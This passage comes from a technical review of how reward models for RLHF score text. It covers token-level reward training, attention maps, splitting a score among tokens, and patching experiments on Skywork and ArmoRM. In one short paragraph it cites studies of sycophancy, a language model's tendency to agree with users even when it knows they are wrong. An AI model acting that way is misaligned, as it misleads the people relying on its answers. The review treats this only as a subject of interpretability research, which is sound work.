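The penalty also discourages long responses, since those are the most likely to hit the cap. A policy can therefore learn to write shorter responses even if the reward model doesn't score them higher.

### Training the score at every token

If ordinary training leaves the scores in the middle of a response undefined, developers can train those scores too. Xie and colleagues cut both responses in a pair at random points and train on the shortened pairs, which keep the original label. That label may be wrong for the part that remains, so they drop a shortened pair if an existing reward model disagrees with the label. They also give more weight to pairs with a larger score gap. The method raised GPT-4's ratings of the generated text by 3.6% to 10.3%, but its filter relies on an ordinary reward model's scores for unfinished text, which is a weakness.

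*Streaming Looking Ahead with Token-level Self-reward* (Zhang, Hong and Yu, 2025) adds a small reward network alongside every layer of a policy based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The network outputs a score at every token, and the Bradley-Terry loss compares the two responses' average scores. Because the loss constrains only these averages, a response could get the right average from a few extreme scores, and each token's score need not be a good forecast.

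To check individual tokens, Zhang and colleagues introduced a token-level reward curve, which shows how often the model's judgement agrees with the reference judgement at each percentage of the response's length. The area under the curve summarises the whole response. Their design with 35.7 million extra parameters had a larger area than a four-layer network with 50.3 million parameters on top of the policy. The reference judgements came from ArmoRM, which had also labelled the training data, so the curve measures how well a model predicts ArmoRM's judgements rather than people's.

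Nikulkov's method, called TCRM, gives each token a target. It adds two penalties to the usual loss:

loss = Bradley-Terry loss + 0.1 · Σ(r_k − r_(k+1))² + 0.01 · Σ(r_k − r_final)²

Here r_k is the score at token k, and the sums cover both responses. The first penalty pulls each score towards the next one, and the second pulls it towards the final score. Training treats the later score in each bracket as fixed and adjusts the earlier one to match it. The best prediction under squared error is the average, so if half of the responses that begin in a certain way end with a score of 4 and half with 0, the ideal score at that point is 2.

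| Base model | Middle token, ordinary | Middle token, TCRM | Final token, ordinary | Final token, TCRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 48.0% | 63.5% | 83.9% | 84.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 52.3% | 57.6% | 86.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.4% | 78.1% | 90.3% | 89.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.0% | 74.3% | 90.3% | 90.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.1% | 88.7% | 93.2% | 93.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 60.1% | 88.9% | 93.5% | 93.6% |
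| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.1% | 84.7% | 92.6% | 92.5% |

The first half of a response therefore often contains enough information to tell which response is better, but ordinary training doesn't make the score reflect it. Some of that information could be length, since the middle token of a longer response comes later. Implicit reward models trained with DPO also did well halfway through, at 74% to 80%, but reached only 78% to 84% at the end.

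The penalties need careful tuning. With only the second penalty, raising its weight from 0.01 to 1 lowered the Llama model's final accuracy from 92.7% to 72.8%.

A drop in the score also doesn't necessarily mark the exact location of an error, even when the forecasts are good. ProcessBench tests whether models can find the first wrong step in a maths solution, and its F1 score combines accuracy on correct and faulty solutions. The Llama-based TCRM trained on Skywork preferences had an average F1 of 23.7. Training on maths solutions labelled only by their final answers raised this to 44.9, but the best model trained on labels for individual steps reached 78.3.

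Adding up token scores as rewards can make a policy's responses too long. In *Self-Rewarding PPO* (2025), responses grew uncontrollably because almost every token received a non-negative reward. Moving the whole reward to the end token fixed this. Rewarding the change in a TCRM score from one token to the next should also prevent it, because the changes add up to the final score however long the response is.

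Even TCRM's score often jumps at the end token. Nikulkov expected this because, until the response ends, another sentence could add a mistake or supply a missing answer. The end token shows that the response is complete, so cutting it off removes information even when the model has learned to score all the earlier positions.

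## What does the final token attend to?

*Lost in the Context* (Dou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) mapped the attention of an 8-billion-parameter reward model. About three quarters of the final token's attention went to special tokens, and the rest was split between the conversation and the response. An attention weight shows how heavily a head draws on a token, but not what it gets from that token or whether the score changes as a result, so these figures don't establish that the score depends mostly on special tokens. Experiments that change the text are a better guide. They suggest that some reward models use the prompt too little, although it would be an overstatement to say they ignore it.

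### Attention weights from the readout position

Each attention head computes its own weights. If q is the query at the readout position, k_i is the key of token i, and d is the length of these vectors, the weight on token i is

α_i = exp(q·k_i/√d) / Σ_j exp(q·k_j/√d)

The sum runs over every token up to and including the readout token, which can attend to itself.

Suppose a conversation has only four tokens, and the score comes from the last one. The made-up numbers below describe one attention head in the last layer. The "effect at full weight" is what a token's value would add to the score if the head put all its attention on that token. It equals the dot product of the value with the reward direction, after the head's output matrix has mapped the value into the residual stream.

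| Token | q·k/√d | Attention weight | Effect at full weight | Actual contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of text | 2 | 0.53 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Question | 0 | 0.07 | 5.0 | 0.36 |
| Answer | 1 | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| End of turn | 1 | 0.20 | −0.5 | −0.10 |

The start token gets over half of the attention and contributes nothing. The question gets 7% and contributes the most.

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so the readout position alone has 1,024 sets of attention weights. Researchers usually average them over heads, layers or both. If a second head in the example put 7% of its attention on the start token, 73% on the question and 10% on each of the other two, the average would be 30%, 40%, 15% and 15%, which describes neither head. Averaging also counts every head equally, even if some barely affect the score.

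### Three quarters on special tokens

Dou and colleagues trained their reward model from Llama-3.1-8B on the 161,000 training pairs in HH-RLHF. They call everything before the response the "context", including the user's latest question. Their maps give attention shares for groups of four layers. The shares below are averages over those groups for HH-RLHF and for 100 samples from RMB, a reward model benchmark that the model had not trained on.

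| Part of the text | HH-RLHF (layers 1–28) | RMB (layers 1–32) |
|---|---|---|
| Start token | 41% | 42% |
| End token between context and response | 34% | 33% |
| Context | 15% | 14% |
| Response | 10% | 12% |

Dou and colleagues conclude that the model relies on the response and attends too little to the context. The maps support only part of this conclusion. The context's share of attention is small, but on HH-RLHF it was at least as large as the response's in six of the seven layer groups. The maps do not adjust for length, so the response might still get more attention per token if contexts are much longer than responses.

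The two special tokens probably play different roles. The start token comes first, so the causal mask makes its state the same in every conversation, and it carries no information about the text. Heads may attend to it because their attention weights must sum to 1 even when no other token is useful. Earlier work that Dou and colleagues cite found that language models often attend heavily to tokens with little meaning.

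The end token between context and response comes after the whole context, so its state can contain a summary of the context. If it does, some of the 34% is indirect attention to the context. That possibility is also a reason to leave special tokens unchanged when editing a model's internal states. Similarly, by the last layer, the state at an ordinary token such as a full stop can reflect everything before it, so the final token may read the answer by attending heavily to the full stop.

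Attention maps also omit the readout token's own running vector, which passes from layer to layer without any attention weight. Information that earlier layers added to this vector can affect the score even if the last layer's heads attend only to the start token. Patching individual components tests for such effects more directly.

### Changing the context

Dou and colleagues tested how much the model depended on the context by removing progressively more of it from the beginning while keeping the response. Accuracy on HH-RLHF was 72.0% with the full context, 71.9% with half of it removed and 68.5% with 90% removed. They take this as evidence that the model learned a shortcut and bases its score mostly on the response.

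The order of removal weakens this conclusion, because the user's latest question is at the end of the context and is removed last. To find which parts of the context were relevant, Dou and colleagues cut contexts of more than 300 tokens into ten equal segments and showed GPT-4o the full context, the responses and one segment at a time. GPT-4o labeled each segment as relevant or not to judging the responses, and the team double-checked a small sample of the labels. Segments labeled relevant occurred throughout the context but were most common near the end. When the team removed 97% of the context, accuracy fell to 61.8%, so the last few percent did matter. The model still beat random guessing with almost no context, but this is not necessarily a flaw, since some responses are rude or incoherent whatever the question was.

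Dou and colleagues' figure shows that the model distributes its attention within the context differently when it judges correctly than when it judges wrongly. On correctly judged RMB pairs, the first fifth of the context got between 16% and 37% of the context's attention, depending on the layer. On wrongly judged pairs, it got between 15% and 20%, and the last tenth got somewhat more than on correctly judged pairs. Dou and colleagues also report that the model attends more to the context when it judges correctly, but the figure cannot show this because it divides each context's attention into shares that sum to 1.

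In another test, the team rewrote the context so that a good response no longer fitted. In one conversation, a user planning a plant-based diet asks for tips on switching. The response recommends preparing meals in advance and eating a variety of whole foods, and it scored 3.06. In the rewritten version, the user asks for other ways to reduce their environmental impact. The same response mostly misses the point, but it still scored 2.91.

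Such examples are weaker evidence than they seem. Scores from different prompts can differ by an arbitrary constant, as *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) also notes, so the rewritten context might have raised the scores of all responses, including some that would still have outscored this one. Scoring a second response in both contexts would have shown whether the increase was specific to the first.

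A larger test used a dataset called RPR, where each item has one question, two responses and two scenarios. Response A is better in one scenario and response B is better in the other. The test checks whether the reward model switches its preference between scenarios, which a constant added to both scores cannot cause. The model failed to switch in 81% of cases, compared with 50% for random guessing. This is the study's best evidence that the model underuses the context. But RPR's scenarios differ from the conversations in HH-RLHF, so a model trained on more varied data might do better.

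### Deleting the question or swapping it

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests on maths in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*. Their reward models learned to predict whether a solution is correct, rather than which of two responses people prefer. The outcome model grades whole solutions. The process models grade each step, and the team used the grade of the last one. For each problem, a language model wrote several solutions and the reward model picked one. The team then repeated the selection with the question deleted, and again with the question replaced by one from a different problem. The table gives the average accuracy of the chosen solutions on four maths benchmarks.

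| Reward model | Solutions per problem | No selection | Correct question | Question deleted | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork process model, 1.5B | 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Skywork process model, 7B | 16 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| Llama outcome model, 8B | 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama process model, 8B | 8 | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

The 7B Skywork model lost only 0.2 points when the question was deleted. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models check whether a solution is internally consistent and rely little on understanding the problem. But replacing the question with a wrong one removed nearly all of the Skywork model's benefit and made both Llama models do worse than no selection. A model that ignored the question would have picked the same solutions whichever question it was given. Changing only the numbers in the question also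 changed the scores, especially on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, where it changed them more than replacing the whole question did.

A likely explanation is that a written solution repeats much of the problem, including its numbers, so the reward model can score the solution without the question, but a conflicting question still affects the score. A small drop in performance after deleting the prompt therefore does not prove that a model ignores it. The same applies to Dou and colleagues' removal test, since a chat response often makes clear what the user asked.

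The results also suggest that removing the question by truncation may do little damage if the response restates it, but more if the answer is short.

### Training a model to use the context

Dou and colleagues' remedy, AttnRM, rewards the model during training for attending to the relevant segments. It maximises

log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) + (β/2)(Z_chosen + Z_rejected) − (γ/2)(J_chosen + J_rejected)

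Z is the average of q·k_i/√d over the relevant context tokens and all layers, where q is the final token's query. J measures how unevenly attention is spread over those tokens, and it stops the model from raising Z by concentrating attention on a few of them. β was set to 0.5 and γ to 0.2. On RMB, the context's average share of attention rose from 14% to 33%, while the share of special tokens fell from about 75% to 52%. A higher Z does not guarantee such a shift, because a model could raise Z by adding the same amount to every token's q·k/√d, which would leave the attention weights unchanged.

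The gain in accuracy was much smaller. Averaged over WebGPT, SHP and the two parts of RMB, none of which the model had trained on, accuracy rose from 58.8% to 60.7%. WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models and does nothing about attention, reached 60.1%. The policies improved more clearly. GPT-4o compared responses to 100 prompts from policies trained with AttnRM and with the standard reward model:

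| Task | AttnRM better | Tie | Standard better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 62 | 9 | 29 |
| Helpfulness | 38 | 40 | 22 |
| Harmlessness | 36 | 44 | 20 |

Summaries are also where a judge most needs the context, because a well-written summary can still misrepresent the post. In the diet example, AttnRM's score fell from 2.89 to 1.57 after the rewrite, although the objection about constants applies to this drop too.

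Some of the benefit came from choosing the right segments. Excluding ties, AttnRM's policy won 63.8% of comparisons on prompts like those in training when GPT-4o had labelled the relevant segments, and 57.5% when the method encouraged attention to the whole context. On unfamiliar prompts, the difference was smaller (65.1% against 62.8%).

Zang (2025), in *Alleviating Attention Hacking in Discriminative Reward Modeling through Interaction Distillation*, also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on HH-RLHF and found too much attention on late tokens. Attention grew steadily over the prompt and response when the model judged correctly, but jumped near the end when it judged wrongly. Zang attributes this to the causal mask. The mask does prevent the prompt's states from changing once the response is known, but it lets the final token attend to everything before it.

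Zang's remedy trains the reward model to imitate the attention of DeBERTa, a smaller model that has no causal mask and processes both responses together. Average accuracy over six categories of RMB and RewardBench rose from 64.8% to 68.1%. Much of the benefit depended on first training DeBERTa on SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. Without that step, the policy's win rate fell by 5.4 points. DeBERTa may therefore be passing on knowledge about how sentences relate, and the experiment does not show that poor attention caused the original errors.

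A third approach does not change the attention weights. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) treats a response's embedding (a vector that represents its content) as the sum of a part that reflects what the prompt asks for and a part that would be the same for any prompt. It trains a decoder to reconstruct the prompt's embedding from the response's, and uses this to push the reward model towards responses that fit the prompt.

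### Dividing the score among tokens

Attention weights have also had a practical use. In ordinary RLHF, the policy gets its whole reward at the end of a response and has to work out which tokens earned it. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide the score among the tokens in proportion to the final token's attention. They take the weights from the reward model's last layer, average them over heads, and rescale them to sum to 1 over the tokens the policy wrote. The reward for token t is

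R_t = β·α_t·r, plus (1 − β)·r if t is the last token

Here r is the reward model's score, and β sets how much of it to spread across the tokens. The token rewards always add up to r, so spreading the score changes only the learning and leaves the best possible policy the same.

In the four-token example, the policy wrote the answer and the end-of-turn token. Their weights are equal, so with β = 1 each would get half the score, even though this head's reading of the end-of-turn token lowered the score. Attention weights are never negative, so the good and bad parts of a response all get a reward with the same sign, a problem Chan and colleagues acknowledge.

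The method was compared with two baselines, one that spreads the score evenly and one that gives all of it at the end. The figures are average rewards during training.

| Task | By attention | Evenly | All at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews (GPT-2) | 8.32 | 6.60 | 7.21 |
| Summaries (GPT-J, 6B) | 9.18 | 9.03 | 9.03 |
| Dialogue (OpenLLaMA, 7B) | 6.55 | 6.44 | 5.78 |

In the film review task, training with attention-based rewards matched the ordinary method's best result in fewer than half as many steps. On dialogue, the automatic judge AlpacaEval preferred the policy trained with these rewards to the ordinary one 69% of the time, but spreading the score evenly across tokens achieved most of that gain without using any information about them. The differences on summaries were within the margin of error. Only the film review task gives good evidence that attention picks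 out useful tokens, and that task used the smallest policy and took its reward from a sentiment classifier.

### Checking attention against deletions and gradients

A more direct way to measure a token's contribution is to remove it and score the text again. The result depends on what else is present, since deleting "not" from "not good" has a different effect from deleting it once "good" is already gone. Shapley values account for this by averaging a token's effect over every order in which the tokens could be added. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses them to divide up the score. An exact calculation for N pieces of text needs 2^N scores, or more than a million for 20 pieces, so *SCAR* groups words into phrases or sentences and uses an approximation.

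One of their examples is a film review that calls some scenes initially disturbing and ends with "powerful and moving story." Attention assigned much of the credit to the final full stop and almost none to important earlier words. Shapley values gave "moving" 4.0 and the full stop 0.8, and several tokens in the first half got negative values. The network may still use the full stop to collect information about the review, but crediting it does not help a policy learn which words to write.

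AI judges preferred policies trained with Shapley values to those trained with attention 60.3% of the time on summaries and 54.9% on dialogue. Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025) got less consistent results in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*. They compared attention with SHAP, a way to estimate Shapley values, and LIME, which masks random sets of tokens and fits a linear model to the scores. For each method, they measured the trained policy's win rate against the policy before reinforcement learning.

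| How the score was divided | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| All at the end | 48.7% | 57.6% |
| Attention | 51.4% | 61.4% |
| SHAP | 54.0% | 53.8% |
| LIME | 54.4% | 59.2% |

Attention did worse than both deletion methods on one dataset and better than both on the other. These comparisons are an indirect test, because a policy can learn well from a poor explanation of the score, much as it did when the score was split evenly. Deletion also has a weakness, because it produces broken text unlike anything the reward model saw in training. Koo and colleagues also found that nearly all the methods gave substantial credit to the final token, and they suspect this is because the reward model was trained to produce its score there.

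Gradients avoid scoring broken text. The gradient of the score with respect to a token's input vector shows how a small change to that vector would move the score, counting every route through the network and not just the last layer's attention. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) uses it to estimate the effect of replacing each token with padding:

effect of token i ≈ (e_i − e_pad)·∇r

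Here e_i and e_pad are the input vectors of the token and of padding, and ∇r is the gradient at position i. One backward pass gives the estimates for all tokens, and these can be negative. The formula assumes the score changes linearly between the two vectors, which may be far from true for a whole word.

In *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use gradients to estimate whether making each token more likely would raise the score. They then give a larger share of the planned update to the tokens where it should help most. They tested this with two Skywork reward models on policies based on Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B. Their method beat GRPO, a common training method that gives every token in a response equal credit, on all four measures. Attention-based rewards also beat an even split in Chan and colleagues' experiments, so it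 remains unclear whether gradients identify the important tokens better than attention does.

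## At what depth does the verdict form, and which components produce it?

In Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, most of the score gap between a better and a worse response appears along the reward direction in about the last four of 32 layers, and the last MLPs contribute most to it. This shows where the network writes the score. The judgement behind the score could form much earlier, in directions that the reward head does not read. Researchers can test for this by changing one component and rerunning the model, but the results published with *reward-lens* come from a few response pairs and a method that works poorly when responses differ in length.

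### Splitting the score among components

The final vector at the readout position, x, is the sum of the 65 parts described earlier, here called c₀ to c₆₄. Before the reward head reads x, a Llama model divides it by its root-mean-square size, s, and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. The gains are fixed numbers, so they can be folded into the reward direction to give a new vector w′. The score is then

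r = w′·x/s + b = w′·c₀/s + w′·c₁/s + … + w′·c₆₄/s + b

Each term w′·c/s is one component's attribution, and these terms plus b add up exactly to the score. For a pair of responses, subtracting the rejected response's attributions from the chosen response's gives each component's contribution to the score gap, and b cancels. If the last MLP adds 1.2 to the chosen response's score and −0.3 to the rejected one's, it accounts for 1.5 points of the gap.

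The split does not predict the score after a change to one component, because every later component would receive a different input.

According to its documentation, *reward-lens* multiplies each component's output by w without applying the normalisation, so the terms add up to w·x + b, which is not quite the model's score. But Nadaf describes a check in which the contributions match the score to floating-point precision, which would require the normalisation. It is therefore unclear whether the published attributions are in true score units.

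### The reward lens

The logit lens is an older technique that applies a language model's output layer to its earlier states, to see which next token the model would predict if it stopped there. Nadaf's reward lens does the same with the reward direction. After layer l, the gap between two responses is

Δ_l = w·(h_chosen − h_rejected)

where both states come from layer l at the readout position. Nadaf summarises each pair by the depth at which Δ first reaches half of its final value, as a fraction of the network's layers. A depth of 0.90 is around layer 29 of 32. The table gives the mean and standard deviation across RewardBench pairs, with the average size of the final gap.

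| Kind of pair | Pairs | Skywork depth | Skywork gap | ArmoRM depth | ArmoRM gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 200 | 0.90 ± 0.13 | 6.4 | 0.73 ± 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Safety | 200 | 0.90 ± 0.11 | 9.4 | 0.78 ± 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Correctness | 200 | 0.91 ± 0.11 | 4.5 | 0.64 ± 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Verbosity | 95 | 0.93 ± 0.06 | 5.2 | 0.68 ± 0.24 | 0.05 |

Skywork's gap forms late for every kind of pair. ArmoRM's forms earlier on average and varies much more from pair to pair. Nadaf interprets this as a result of ArmoRM's design, which uses 19 ratings and a gate.

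That explanation is hard to accept, because the ratings and the gate sit on top of a frozen network and could not have shaped its internal states. The lens also leaves out the gate and uses the plain average of the 19 directions. For ArmoRM, the lens shows how an ordinary reward model's states line up with a direction the network was not trained to write to.

The size of the gap may also explain some of the difference. The measure records the first time Δ reaches half its final value, so when the final gap is tiny, a chance fluctuation in an early layer can reach that threshold. ArmoRM's results are consistent with this explanation, because the four kinds of pair fall in the same order by depth as by gap. Correctness has the smallest gap, the earliest depth and the widest spread. Four points are little evidence, but Nadaf could test the explanation by leaving out the pairs with the smallest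 gaps.

Nadaf also compared the two models' curves on one pair of each kind and found correlations of 0.81 to 0.85. This is weak evidence that the models form preferences in a similar way, because any two curves that start near zero and end at a positive gap tend to correlate.

### What a fixed direction can miss

Training fits w only to the final state. An earlier layer could separate good responses from bad ones perfectly along a direction at right angles to w, and the reward lens would show no gap between them at that layer.

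The logit lens has the same weakness. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that it is biased towards some words until the end of the network, and that what it extracts varies by model and layer. To address this, the tuned lens fits a separate conversion for each layer and applies it before the output layer. A tuned reward lens would likewise fit one direction per layer to predict the final score. Nadaf did not build one, although the library's documentation discusses the idea for language models.

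Work on ordinary language models suggests that tuning the lens to each layer could change the results a lot. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) fitted a separate linear probe at each layer to predict what a model prefers. Predictions from layer 2 already correlated at about 0.6 with the model's preferences, and accuracy rose smoothly to a plateau in the middle and late layers. The probes' directions kept changing until about layer 26, so a lens that applied the final direction at every layer would have missed much of what the early probes detected.

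*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) trained probes at every layer to tell preferred responses from rejected ones. Accuracy again peaked in the middle-to-late layers, at above 75% on Nectar, a preference dataset, and about 60% on HH-RLHF. Both studies used language models without a reward head, so the depths they found may not carry over to Skywork. Preference training could also move the judgement to later layers, because it adjusts the last layers and the head together.

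ProbeRM performed only slightly worse when it read just the last layer, which shows that earlier states add little once the final state is available. This does not establish at what depth the verdict forms, because it does not show how well an early layer would do alone. Even a probe that did well on an early layer would not prove that the score depends on that layer, because a probe can find information that the network never uses.

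### The last MLPs write most of the score

Nadaf also ranked the components by the size of their attribution on each pair and counted how often each one made the top ten. Random ranking would put a given component in the top ten for about 31 of 200 pairs. The last MLP made the top ten for at least 192 of 200 pairs in both models and all three kinds of pair tested.

In Skywork, the preceding MLP made the top ten almost as often, for 195 to 197 pairs. The MLP in layer 30 ranked third for helpfulness and safety, and the one in layer 29 ranked third for correctness. ArmoRM's attributions were more scattered below the top component. On safety pairs, its second most frequent component was the MLP in layer 13, which made the top ten for 139 of 200 pairs.

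Skywork also relied on nearly the same components for every kind of pair. Nadaf listed the ten most-attributed components for each kind, then compared two lists at a time by dividing the number of components they shared by the number that appeared in either list. The ratio was 0.82 to 1.00 for Skywork, so at least nine of the ten matched, and 0.43 to 0.67 for ArmoRM, where six to eight matched.

These figures are not independent evidence for the late depths. The state after layer l is the sum of everything added so far, so Δ_l is a running total of the components' shares of the gap. If the last few MLPs supply most of the gap, the halfway point has to come late.

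The late MLPs might compare the answer with the question and determine which response is better. Alternatively, earlier layers might do this, and the late MLPs might only convert the result into the direction that the head reads. The attributions would be the same in either case.

### Patching and redundancy

Activation patching tests how much a reward model's score depends on a given component. In the version Nadaf used, the model scores the chosen response twice, first normally and then with one component's output replaced by that component's output on the rejected response. The patching effect is the fall in score from the first run to the second.

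A made-up network shows how far this can differ from attribution. Component C, in an early layer, detects whether an answer is correct and records the result along a direction orthogonal to the reward direction. Component A reads this record and adds 4 to the score if the answer is correct. Component B, in a later layer, is a backup that adds 4 if the record is positive and A has added nothing. All three add 0 to the score of a wrong answer. The table shows the score of a correct answer when some components' outputs are replaced with their outputs on a wrong answer.

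| Patched | A adds | B adds | Score | Patching effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 0 | 4 | – |
| A | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

A has an attribution of 4 and a patching effect of 0, and for C the values are reversed. Both methods are correct, since A did write the score and the network could do without A. Patching components one at a time would also make A and B both look unimportant, although the score depends on having at least one of them.

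Researchers have reported similar mismatches in language models. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, and found the attention head whose attention shifted most when the model was prompted to be sycophantic. Removing that head barely changed the output. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) switched off 57 of the 5,120 attention heads in a 70-billion-parameter model without a measurable change in behaviour, and attributed this to redundant pathways. Patching those heads did shift the gap between the model's raw scores for competing answers, which is a finer measure than how often the model agrees. The heads may therefore have had an effect too small to change many answers.

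### Attribution against patching in Skywork and ArmoRM

Nadaf patched each of the 64 attention parts and MLPs in turn and ranked them by the size of the effect. The table compares this ranking with the ranking by attribution. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings were identical.

| Kind of pair | Skywork | p | ArmoRM | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | 0.0002 | −0.282 | 0.024 |
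| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.042 | +0.125 | 0.325 |
| Safety | −0.067 | 0.598 | +0.075 | 0.556 |
| Mean | −0.256 | | −0.027 | |

On the Skywork helpfulness pair, the last three MLPs had the largest attributions (5.60, 1.90 and 0.91). The largest patching effects came from the first MLP (30.31), the second MLP (11.53) and the first attention part (6.09), while the late MLPs had effects near zero. On the correctness pair, the attention parts of layers 10, 12 and 15 had the largest effects, between 13 and 16 points.

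Nadaf concludes that attribution does not predict causal importance, and explains this by redundancy. When a late MLP changes, other paths compensate, but nothing downstream can make up for damage to an early layer.

Each correlation comes from only one pair, the first of its kind in the data, whereas the depth results come from 695 pairs. A full set of patches took about 30 minutes on one GPU, which may be why only one pair was used. The p-values are based on the 64 components within that pair, so they cannot show whether another pair would give the same result. They also treat the components as independent, although neighbouring layers feed into each other. Extreme components have a lot of influence in such a small sample. For ArmoRM on correctness, the ordinary correlation was +0.42, but the rank correlation was only +0.125.

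Redundancy also cannot explain the result for the last MLP. Only normalisation and the reward head follow it, so no later component could compensate. If a patch replaced the last MLP's output at the readout position, the score should change by about that MLP's share of the gap.

The way *reward-lens* handles length offers a simpler explanation. The two responses in a pair usually differ in length, and the tool copies a component's output position by position, up to the length of the shorter one. The patch therefore works as intended only when the lengths match. If the rejected response is shorter, the patch never reaches the end of the chosen one. The last MLP affects the score only through its output at that final position, so its measured effect is exactly zero, whatever it actually contributes. If the rejected response is longer, the readout position receives an output from partway through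 the rejected response, where ordinary training leaves the score largely undefined.

The same problem weakens patches in other late layers. A change at an earlier position can reach the readout position only through attention in a later layer. Only one attention layer remains after the second-to-last MLP, compared with 31 after the first. When the patch misses the end of the text, the method itself therefore skews large effects toward the early layers, where attributions are small. This could produce a negative correlation even if the network had no redundancy.

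The effect of 30.31 suggests a separate problem. Replacing all the states in the chosen response's run with the rejected response's states would lower the score by the gap between the two responses' scores, which averages 6.4 for helpfulness pairs. A drop almost five times as large probably means that the patched run no longer resembles either response.

This can easily happen in the first layer, where the MLP's output depends heavily on which word is at each position. Both responses share the same prompt, so the patch changes nothing in the prompt. From the first differing word onwards, it mixes two unrelated texts. One position might combine the starting vector for "protein" with the first MLP's output for "however". Every later layer then works on a state that no real text would produce. The large effect shows that the network needs a coherent input, which would be true wherever the judgement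 forms.

*reward-lens* can check for this problem by flagging patched outputs that lie beyond a threshold distance from the outputs normal texts produce, but Nadaf does not report using this check on these pairs. Early layers do sometimes matter for specific reasons. In their work on SteerRM, Sun and colleagues found that formatting features are concentrated in the first four layers. But if swapping the whole sequence at a layer has an effect, we can't tell from that effect whether the layer carries such a feature or just the words themselves.

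The made-up network shows that attribution and patching measure different things, so neither can replace the other. But these correlations are weak evidence of how much the two differ in Skywork. A better test would use many pairs of equal-length texts that differ in only a few words, such as a right and a wrong number, and would patch the readout position separately from the other positions.

### Circuits in judges

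Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, controlled for length. They studied five chat models with 7 to 27 billion parameters that were asked to rate text from 1 to 5. These models write their rating as a token and have no reward head. The team's measure was the expected rating:

expected rating = 1·P(1) + 2·P(2) + … + 5·P(5)

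Each test used two prompts with the same number of tokens, one deserving a high rating and one a low rating. The team used gradients to estimate how much each connection between components contributed to the difference in the model's output. They then ran the model on one prompt, with the most important connections set to their values from the other, to measure how much of the difference this reproduced.

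In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, restoring 200 connections or fewer recovered nearly all of it. On RewardBench, five connections were enough in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, but the same method recovered almost nothing in the 12-billion-parameter version.

The connections that different tasks shared were mostly in the middle-to-late layers. Feldhus and colleagues also traced the same judgements when the models answered yes or no. They found that a shared part produced the judgement and separate parts, typically late attention heads, turned it into a rating or a yes-or-no answer. In one worked example, the shared part also included early MLPs that encode the input.

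Switching off the shared part made the models' ratings collapse. It usually harmed their factual knowledge less than switching off an equally large random set of components, but the harm could still be severe. In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on clinical questions fell from 78% to 48% without the shared part, and to 20% after random removals. The shared part is therefore not used only for judging.

If scalar reward models work in a similar way, the late MLPs in Skywork may act as the output stage, and the judgement may form some layers earlier. This is a guess, because reward training replaces the output stage and can change the rest of the network. Other work on judges also points to late layers. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, used sparse autoencoders on models scoring summaries. Only a few features separated high-scoring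 from low-scoring summaries, and most were in later layers. Probes using a few dozen of them usually agreed with expert ratings better than the judges' own scores did.

That last result may not extend to reward models. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) also found that judges' internal states can contain preference information that doesn't reach the final verdict, but it did not find this on two benchmarks where the judge scored one answer at a time. Scalar reward models also usually score one answer at a time.

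In a much smaller experiment, *Alignment is Localized* (2025) located preferences in a single middle layer. It patched activations between a base model and its preference-trained version and found the largest effect at layer 8 of 16. A regression that predicted the effect of training from how far each layer's activations had moved gave nonzero weight only to layer 8. But the regression used a penalty that sets most weights to zero, which tends to keep one layer and drop its neighbours when they change together. The experiment also used little data and one pair of models, and it studied a policy, not a reward model.

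### Neurons in small reward models

Direct work on reward model circuits is at an early stage. *Circuit-Aware Reward Training* (Liu, 2025) proposed looking for components that handle rare kinds of comparison and confirming their role by patching, but reported no experiments.

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, ran experiments on 54 small reward models. They trained six base models from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, each with at most 1.7 billion parameters, on the helpful part of HH-RLHF, the harmless part, or both, with three random seeds for each combination. In each reward model, they averaged the activation of every MLP neuron over the relevant data and selected the top 10% of neurons.

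The selected neurons were mostly in the last third of the layers. This may not show that the verdict forms late, because the method selected neurons by activation size. If activations are generally larger in late layers, the method would pick late neurons whatever they did.

The selected neurons do affect accuracy. Setting them to zero in the harmless models lowered accuracy on safety tasks by 12 points on average. In the helpful models, it lowered accuracy on helpfulness tasks by 7 points and raised accuracy on safety tasks by about 5. Tanwar and Atanasova take the rise as evidence that helpfulness neurons suppress harmless behaviour.

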